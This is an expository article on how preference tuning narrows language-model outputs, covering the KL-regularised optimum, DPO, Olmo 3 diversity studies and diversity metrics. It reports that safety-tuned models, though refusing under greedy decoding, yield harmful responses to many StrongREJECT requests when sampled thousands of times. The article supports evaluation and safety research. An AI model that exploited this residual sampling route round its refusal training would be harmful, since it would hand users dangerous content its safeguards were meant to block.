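# Diversity measures over sampled language-model responses and the estimation of rare harmful outputs after preference tuning

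## How preference tuning reshapes the responses a model samples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the response a user receives is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Preference tuning is a stage of training that shifts probability towards responses that people, or models standing in for them, judge to be better. Developers use it to make models helpful and to train them to refuse dangerous requests. It also concentrates probability on a few kinds of response. This makes acceptable alternatives scarce, which researchers call diversity collapse, and makes harmful responses rare, though their probability generally stays above zero.

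This raises the question of whether scoring a set of sampled responses for diversity can restore, or at least reveal, the responses that tuning made rare. It also raises the question of how an evaluator can reliably estimate the probability of a rare harmful response from few samples.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model sixteen times for a phishing email and gets sixteen refusals. After release, users send the same prompt a million times. If the model complies on one draw in a hundred, sixteen refusals are still the likely result ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$), but the million prompts produce about 10,000 phishing emails. If it complies on seven draws in a million, sixteen refusals are nearly certain, and the million prompts produce about seven emails. The evaluator sees sixteen refusals in both cases. A diversity score on those texts measures how much the refusals differ from one another and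 doesn't account for phishing emails that were never sampled.

### The response distribution

A model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

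Decoding settings change the token probabilities before a token is sampled. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas for two common settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature divides every logit by a constant $t$ before the softmax, so values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. As $t$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its top token. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the kept tokens to sum to 1. The response distribution is the set of probabilities over all responses to one prompt under stated decoding settings, so the same network has different response distributions at temperature 0.5 and temperature 1.

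To count harmful responses, an evaluator needs a judge, which is a classifier, model or person that decides whether a response is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write the judge as a function $h$ that equals 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. They define the query risk of a prompt $x$ as the probability that $h(y; x) = 1$ for a response $y$ sampled from the model. The judge's labels don't measure variety, so the evaluator also needs a measure of distance between texts. This can come from embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts but don't indicate whether they are harmful. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, embed a group of responses with a pretrained encoder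 and measure the volume that the vectors span, which is the idea behind the determinantal score.

### From comparisons to a training objective

Preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, that is, further training to reproduce high-quality example responses. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, this model produces pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people mark which of the two they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from those marks to give each response a number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers to the choices:

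$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. With a reward gap of 2, the higher-reward response has an 88% chance of winning. With a gap of 8, the lower-reward response wins about one comparison in 3,000.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

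Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, where tuning starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given increase in divergence.

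Without the KL penalty, the objective does not reward variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution then puts all probability on the single response with the highest reward, even if the reward function captures human preferences perfectly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, add that if several responses tie for the highest reward, moving all the probability to one of them is still optimal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL term only opposes.

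### The optimum, and why it has no new zeros

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuned probability is thus proportional to reference probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

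$$-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

For any finite reward, the exponential is greater than zero, so a response has probability zero under $\pi^*$ only if it had probability zero under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any other response $y$, as $\pi(y \mid x)$ shrinks towards zero, the rate at which adding probability to $y$ reduces the KL penalty grows without bound and eventually outweighs any finite loss of reward. Giving probability to a response that the reference model excludes would make the penalty infinite. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes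 that the softmax necessarily gives every token some probability, so a reference model with a softmax output does not exclude any response on its own.

Giving forbidden responses a probability of exactly zero would require a different target distribution. Korbak and colleagues describe one that sets the reference probability of every forbidden response to 0, leaves the others unchanged, and then renormalises. This is equivalent to giving forbidden responses a reward of minus infinity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the standard KL objective cannot have such a filtered distribution as its direct target, because its optimum keeps every response that the reference model allows.

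### A behaviour at 2% before tuning

Take an invented case. On some prompt, the reference model shows an unwanted behaviour with probability 0.02. Every response that shows it has a reward 8 below that of every other response, and $\beta = 1$. Only reward differences matter, because adding the same constant to all rewards changes $Z$ by the same factor, so set the other rewards to 0. Then

$$\pi^*(\text{behaviour}) = \frac{0.02 \times e^{-8}}{0.02 \times e^{-8} + 0.98} \approx \frac{0.0000067}{0.98} \approx 0.0000068,$$

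or about 7 in a million. Tuning has cut the probability by a factor of nearly 3,000. Sixteen draws would contain the behaviour in about one batch out of 9,000. A million draws would contain it 6.8 times on average, and at least once with probability 0.999.

Lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 0.5 reduces the probability of the same behaviour from about 370 in a million to about 2 in a billion.

Acceptable responses go through the same arithmetic. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the optimum as a ratio, in which $Z$ cancels:

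$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two good answers are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, tuning with $\beta = 0.001$ (a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used) makes one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a correct but unusual solution that was 300 times less likely than the usual one remains 300 times less likely. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a systematic neglect of rare but valid reasoning paths. When the rarer response has the higher reward, which response is more likely after tuning depends on $\beta$. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, with rewards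 of 0.75 and 1.0 and log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, the rarer response becomes the more likely one once $\beta$ drops below about 0.13.

The same formula therefore suppresses harmful responses and reduces variety, and it doesn't distinguish harmful responses from those that are merely second-best. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the absence of zero probabilities as a guarantee against collapse. That guarantee is weak, because nobody will ever see a response whose probability is positive but as small as $10^{-43}$.

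### Where the formula stops being a guide

The gap of 8 was an assumption about the reward model, which, as Korbak and colleagues stress, is only a proxy for what people want. Suppose it wrongly scores a tenth of the unwanted responses, say those in an unusual style, only 1 below the wanted ones. These responses have a probability of 0.002 under the reference model and about 0.00075 after tuning. The total probability of an unwanted response is then about 760 in a million, about 110 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the mis-scored tenth.

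Actual training also stops short of the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as an example of an approximate optimiser, in which the model repeatedly samples responses, receives rewards and updates. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that many such algorithms optimise surrogates of the objective. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may not be able to represent the optimal distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the KL divergence reaches some threshold, which makes the stated $\beta$ a poor guide to how far a given model has moved.

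These errors matter most for rare responses. In the example, a tuned model that shows the behaviour ten times too often, at 68 in a million, falls short of the best attainable objective by only about 0.0001. Training can therefore look finished by any ordinary measure and still leave the risk off by a factor of ten. Sampling makes this worse, because a behaviour with a probability of 7 in a million appears once in about 146,000 draws, so the reward model almost never scores it. Further changes in its probability then depend on how updates to other responses carry over to it.

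Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the sampling and the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the optimum for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and insert this into the Bradley–Terry formula. $Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels. What remains is a loss on the tuned model's own probabilities for the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

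$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The DPO loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, however wide it already is. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) analyses the gradient and finds that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. The analysis is theoretical and does not establish where the removed probability goes.

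The last difference between the formula and practice is decoding, which can give a response a probability of exactly zero. For example, a tuned model might open its reply with "I" at probability 0.90, "Sorry" at 0.07 and "Sure" at 0.03. Top-p truncation at 0.95 keeps the first two and gives "Sure" probability zero, along with every response that begins with it. Temperature 0.5 without truncation only lowers "Sure" to about 0.001. Truncation also rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so a harmful response made up entirely of kept tokens becomes more likely.

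### Impossible, rare and unobserved

"The model doesn't do that" can mean that a response is impossible, rare, or unobserved. A response is impossible if its probability is exactly zero under the stated decoding settings. Only the decoder or a hard filter can establish this, not a sample, and it must be established again if the settings change. A response is rare if its probability is small but positive, which is a claim about the response distribution and needs an estimate with a margin of error. A response is unobserved if it doesn't appear in a particular sample, and how much its absence limits its probability depends on the sample's size.

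Angell and colleagues measured how often models give harmful responses that a single greedy response doesn't reveal. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safety training). For each request, they drew one greedy response and then 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, and at least one of its 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. None of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for the remaining 82% of requests, but a harmful response to them may still be possible.

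Part of the increase could come from the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests if each were sampled 10,000 times. The counts support the view that many requests refused under greedy decoding have a nonzero chance of producing a harmful response when sampled, but they don't determine how large that chance is.

The same distinction applies to variety. Chen and colleagues object to temperature and truncation as remedies for collapse because they cannot recover kinds of response absent from the model's learned distribution. A softmax gives every response some probability, so none is strictly absent. The objection could still mean that some kinds are too improbable to appear in any sample of practical size, or that raising the temperature enough to reach them would produce a great deal of nonsense first. Much of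 the loss that users notice is milder. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random personas, it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Other names still appeared, but less often than one would expect in random personas.

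## What shrinks after tuning, and how much

Tuning can reduce the variety of a model's responses by removing bad ones, which is its purpose, or by making the good ones more alike. Suppose a model answers a maths problem sixteen times, making eight different mistakes and reaching the correct answer eight times by four methods. Tuning might replace the mistakes with more correct answers by the same four methods, or it might leave fifteen of the sixteen answers using one method. A diversity score over all sixteen responses falls in both cases, but the user loses something only in the second.

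*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study in which Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text. They found that reinforcement learning with PPO made the summaries less varied, both in wording and in embeddings. Later studies examine which stage of training removes the variety and how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

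### The loss at each stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version on 15 tasks, ranging from maths and code to summaries, stories and contested questions of value. They drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, removed any written-out reasoning, and scored the final answers. Their main score is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

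The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share one base model. Think is trained to reason at length before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning uses about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This is followed by DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Instruct goes through the same three stages but is trained to answer directly, and its data comes from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change in embedding distance that Karouzos and colleagues found at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

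| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Vendi Score, which estimates how many of the 16 responses are effectively distinct, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On story prompts, the tuned Think model used more varied wording, but its stories were more similar in meaning. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

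The 38% loss for Instruct is what remained after a partial recovery. Instruct's supervised stage started from Think's supervised checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, and retraining on broader data restored some of that. RL-Zero's 93% also needs a qualification, because most of its variants changed little in ability either. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K school maths problems at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The exception is a variant with longer training on code, whose first-attempt success on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 1.6% to 66.5% without a fall in its overall embedding distance there.

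The shared decoding settings do not explain the gap. At its recommended temperature of 1.0, the base model had an average embedding distance of 0.37, compared with 0.32 under the shared settings, so the gap would be even larger if the base model were run as recommended.

### Answers without the reasoning

Reasoning before answering might itself make the Think checkpoints' answers more alike, whatever the training data. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning block, so that the checkpoints answered directly. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights.

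On 12 of the 15 tasks, the final model's embedding distance moved by less than 0.06 in either direction. On GSM8K it stayed at 0.05 while accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Distance rose more on the three summarisation tasks, from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 0.092 to 0.167 on the XSum news set. The final Reddit figure is close to the base model's 0.353.

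The summaries also got worse without reasoning. A judge model preferred Think's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries 97.8% of the time with reasoning and 49.6% without it. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably comes from poor summaries. The test gives little reason to expect that switching off reasoning restores good alternatives, but it doesn't show that the format has no effect on variety. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that it also puts the models in a situation their training did not prepare them for.

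### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check, which makes it possible to measure the two kinds of loss separately. Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance over all 16 responses, $D_a$, and over the correct ones only, $D_c$, for prompts with at least two correct responses. The share of the loss that comes from narrowing among correct answers is then

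$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}.$$

A share near 1 means that correct answers lost about as much variety as the whole set did, while a share near 0 means that the lost variety came from errors that tuning removed.

IFEval prompts require text that meets checkable constraints, such as a word limit, but leave the content fairly open. From the base model to the final Think model, $D_a$ fell from 0.349 to 0.196 and $D_c$ from 0.333 to 0.187, so the fall in $D_c$ was 0.146/0.153, or 95%, of the fall in $D_a$. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, $D_a$ fell from 0.291 to 0.089 and $D_c$ from 0.196 to 0.064, a share of 65%. The same calculation for the final Instruct model gives 91% for IFEval and 62% for MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues report lower shares, 83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, but don't state which models they pooled. On either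 set of numbers, more than 80% of the loss on IFEval is variety that a user might have wanted, while a good part of the loss on MBPP comes from removing broken programs.

They put the share at 57–64% for maths and at less than 10% for HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is weak evidence because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Its $D_c$ therefore comes from at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones, while the tuned models' $D_c$ covers nearly the whole set. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, this comparison would hide narrowing.

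Narrowing among correct answers has a practical drawback even when only one final answer is right. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several solutions and take the most frequent answer. This works only if the samples make different mistakes. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room left to improve, so a fairer comparison is between models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, Think without reasoning and an RL-Zero variant both solved about 49%. The RL-Zero variant's correct answers were about twice as far apart, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

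The two kinds of loss are harder to separate when quality can't be checked automatically. A judge model preferred the stories of the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while the effective number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that the better one is nearly the same as the model's other stories for that prompt.

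### More acceptable responses, less variety among them

Shypula and colleagues appear to reach the opposite result. They measure "effective semantic diversity", which counts variety only among responses that meet a quality standard. For programs, they wrote 108 prompts that describe an input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and let the model choose what to compute from it. They sampled 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on every test. The simplest version of the score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples. For stories, they used 100 writing prompts and a judge model that rated quality and similarity.

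One study compared base, supervised and preference-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. On scores that ignore quality (embedding distance for programs, a judge model's similarity ratings for stories), preference-tuned models were less varied than supervised ones, in line with the Olmo 3 results. But on effective semantic diversity, preference-tuned models were more varied, by 0.77 standard deviations on programs and 1.54 on stories. Most of the gain on programs came from reinforcement learning. The difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning on programs was not statistically significant ($p = 0.27$).

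Shypula and colleagues then repeated the comparison on valid programs alone and found the reverse, with preference-tuned models producing duplicates more often than supervised ones. A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Before tuning, 4 programs out of 10 are valid and all 4 do different things, so the score is 0.4. After tuning, 9 out of 10 are valid and they do 6 different things, so the score is 0.6. Ten samples now yield more distinct valid programs, but the share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 100% to 67%.

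The two studies are compatible. Karouzos and colleagues measure how far apart the correct answers are, while Shypula and colleagues mainly measure how many different acceptable answers a fixed number of samples yields. Both find that acceptable responses became more alike. Whether the number of different acceptable answers rises depends on how many responses were acceptable before tuning. If 20% were, tuning can multiply the number of acceptable responses by up to five, which can outweigh a large increase in duplicates. If 90% were, it can add at most a ninth. Almost any name is acceptable in the request for random personas, so better quality can't make up for repetition there.

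The size of the reported gain also depends on how the score combines quality with difference. To compare sets with different numbers of valid programs, Shypula and colleagues use a pairwise score, which is 1 if two programs differ and 0 if they don't. A pair with one valid and one invalid program counts as different. Ten samples with five broken programs and five copies of one working program would score 25/45, or 0.56, despite containing only one distinct working program. For stories, a pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the dissimilarity. If quality rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while dissimilarity halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.13 to 0.32, though a reader who mostly wants different stories would not call that an improvement.

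Quality filtering does not help an evaluator looking for rare harmful responses, because a threshold that rejects harmful text excludes the variety the evaluator wants to find.

### The optimisation target as a cause

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the objective itself. Its optimum amplifies reward gaps exponentially, so a slight majority among annotators can become near-unanimity in the tuned model's responses. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer one view and 45% prefer another. A reward model fitted to these choices under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the views a reward gap of $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.2$. If the reference model expresses both equally often, the tuned optimum expresses the majority view 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$.

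Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how increasing training pressure affects a model's views. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions whose two options express opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three models towards one side of each of six such divides. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from human feedback on Llama-3.1. As training went on, the favoured side came to dominate the answers to neutral prompts, including prompts on topics excluded from training.

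The models also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. For a fixed number of training steps with DPO or reinforcement learning, this loss was larger when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weaker. In most of the failures, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Further training on identification alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged, so a model can have a one-sided default and still be able to express the alternative.

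These experiments show that training on a one-sided signal causes narrowing, but they don't show that the KL-penalised objective in particular is the cause, since supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward or penalty, had the same effects. The objective also can't fully explain the Olmo 3 figures. Think lost most of its variety before any preference training began. Its reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, which in theory leaves nothing to oppose collapse, yet its average variety rose slightly. The theory better fits Instruct's results on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity in one stage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to a reward that favours the dominant correct strategy.

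### Narrow training data

Karouzos and colleagues think the training data best explains when diversity is lost and how sharply. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example responses, so a model that learns from two similar teachers reproduces their narrow range. Think and Instruct used the same kinds of training in the same order, yet Think lost most at the supervised stage and Instruct lost far more than Think at DPO. Think lost 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations about values, where two teachers can hardly represent the range of views. But it also lost 80% on the XSum news summaries, so losses this large aren't specific to contested topics.

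This evidence shows only an association, because the two lineages' data differ in source pool size, content and format, and Instruct inherited Think's weights. Nobody varied the number of teachers while keeping the rest constant. Both lineages also ended with similar variety, 38% and 34% of the base model's, which suggests that broader data delayed the loss more than it prevented it.

### A preference for typical text

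Annotators may also prefer text that feels familiar, even when a less usual response is equally good. Researchers call this typicality bias. To see what it would do, suppose that the learned reward is a true quality score $q(x,y)$ plus a bonus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for responses that the reference model already finds likely. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

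With $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, and a response that was 10 times as likely as an equally good one becomes 100 times as likely. The effect resembles sampling at a low temperature, except that training builds it into the model. It would reduce variety even if the annotators judged quality perfectly.

Testing this hypothesis requires comparing preference labels with reference probabilities among responses of equal quality. The Olmo 3 measurements don't include this comparison, so they can't distinguish typicality bias from the other causes.

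### Elias and the lighthouse

Some of the repetition is hard to explain by what is typical in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model, using five plain prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character named Elias.

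Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so high coverage was expected. The comparison with other text is more informative. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels, 4.0 in the fiction part of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and 52.7 in the stories within its post-training data. A preference for typical text could explain this pattern only if "typical" means typical of the model's output at the start of preference tuning.

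These stories are proportionally more common in the later training stages. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of the 11 words in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The absolute numbers are small, at 548 stories for DPO and 370 for reinforcement learning. They infer that a small dataset can have a disproportionate influence when used with a strong preference-tuning algorithm.

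The formula for the optimum makes this plausible. If a reference model wrote such stories 3.8% of the time, their share of all the post-training stories, then reaching 88% would take a reward advantage of about $5.3\beta$, or roughly half a point at $\beta = 0.1$. Many of the other post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning may teach models to avoid both, which would shift probability to harmless stories about lighthouse keepers. If so, suppressing unwanted stories would have caused some of the repetition among acceptable ones.

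The rising percentages don't show whether the preference data led models to write lighthouse stories or the reverse. Preference datasets often contain responses written by earlier tuned models, so the stories could be in the data because those models already tended to write them. Only Olmo 3's data could be inspected, and extending the explanation to the other three models requires guessing that their developers used similar preference data. Hamilton and Mimno traced the data but did not retrain Olmo 3 without the roughly 3,000 stories, which would test the explanation directly.

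## Common scores for variety in a set of responses

A diversity score measures how much a set of responses to one prompt varies. Each score relies on a definition of difference, which could be based on the responses' wording, subject, claims or usefulness to the person who asked. Scores that use different definitions can therefore rank the same sets in opposite orders.

Take an invented question, "Should we hold the picnic on Sunday?", and two sets of four answers:

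| Rain answers | Date answers |
|---|---|
| No, it will probably rain. | Yes, hold it on Sunday. |
| Better postpone, showers are forecast. | No, hold it on Saturday. |
| Wait for a drier day. | No, hold it on Monday. |
| Sunday looks far too wet. | No, hold it next month. |

The rain answers give the same advice in different words. The date answers give four incompatible pieces of advice in nearly the same words.

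### Repeated wording

The simplest scores count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) gives a pooled form of Distinct-n, which is the number of different n-grams in all the responses divided by the total number of n-grams. Each picnic set has 20 words. The rain answers use 20 different words, so their Distinct-1 is 1.00, while the date answers use only 10, which gives 0.50. Distinct-2, which counts pairs of consecutive words, is 16/16 for the rain answers and 9/16 for the date answers.

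Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) documents this decline on several collections of conversations and proposes a correction, the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD). It divides the number of different tokens $U$ by the number one would expect in $T$ random draws from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely tokens:

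$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EAD as independent of length, but the size of its correction depends on $V$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, sixteen responses of 100 tokens each contain 1,600 tokens, and uniform draws would give an expected 1,575 distinct ones. The correction is under 2%, although real text repeats words like "the" far more often than uniform draws would. For small sets, EAD is therefore nearly the same as Distinct-1 and probably still depends somewhat on length.

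Self-BLEU measures overlap between responses. It is based on BLEU, a score developed to grade machine translation. BLEU computes the share of a text's $n$-grams (runs of $n$ words) that also occur in reference texts, takes the geometric mean over several values of $n$, and penalises very short texts. Self-BLEU scores each response using the others as references, then averages the scores. A low value means high variety. The rain answers share no words, so their self-BLEU is 0. The date answers score 0.66 using $n = 1$ and $n = 2$.

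The choice of $n$ greatly affects the score. In *Texygen* (2018), the benchmark that introduced self-BLEU, one text generator scored 0.95 with runs of up to two words and 0.49 with runs of up to five.

### Distances between embeddings

The average embedding distance used for the Olmo 3 checkpoints is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of response $i$ and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Suppose an encoder gives every pair of rain answers a similarity of 0.70 and every pair of date answers, which share most of their words, 0.85. The distances are then 0.30 and 0.15. Another encoder might reverse the order.

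The Vendi Score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), starts from the same similarities. Put them in an $n \times n$ matrix with ones on the diagonal, divide by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score equals 1 when all responses have the same embedding and $n$ when every pair has similarity 0. For the rain answers, one eigenvalue is 0.775 and the other three are 0.075 each, so the score is 2.18. For the date answers, it is 1.61.

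The Vendi Score can differ between sets that have the same average distance. Two copies each of two unrelated answers have an average distance of 0.67 and a Vendi Score of 2. Four answers in which every pair has similarity 1/3 have the same average distance but a Vendi Score of 3.46. However, both scores depend on the encoder, and Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation.

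*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula to $\big(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\big)^{1/(1-q)}$, where the order $q$ sets how much rare items count. The ordinary score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. For fifteen copies of a refusal and one unrelated response, the score is 1.26 at order 1, 1.86 at order 0.1 and 1.07 at infinite order. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order increases a rare response's effect on the score, but only if the response is in the sample.

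### Contradictions and kinds of answer

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced a diversity score based on these estimates. Karouzos and colleagues use a version in which the similarity of a pair is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both reading orders. The score is 1 minus the average similarity. A set scores 0 if all its members entail one another, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they all contradict one another. If the classifier were confident and detected the shared advice in the rain answers, those answers would score about 0 and the date answers about 2.

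The two responses in a neutral pair may still be useful alternatives, such as "bake bread" and "read a novel" when someone asks for something to do. The 2022 paper therefore also tests a variant that counts neutral pairs as fully different.

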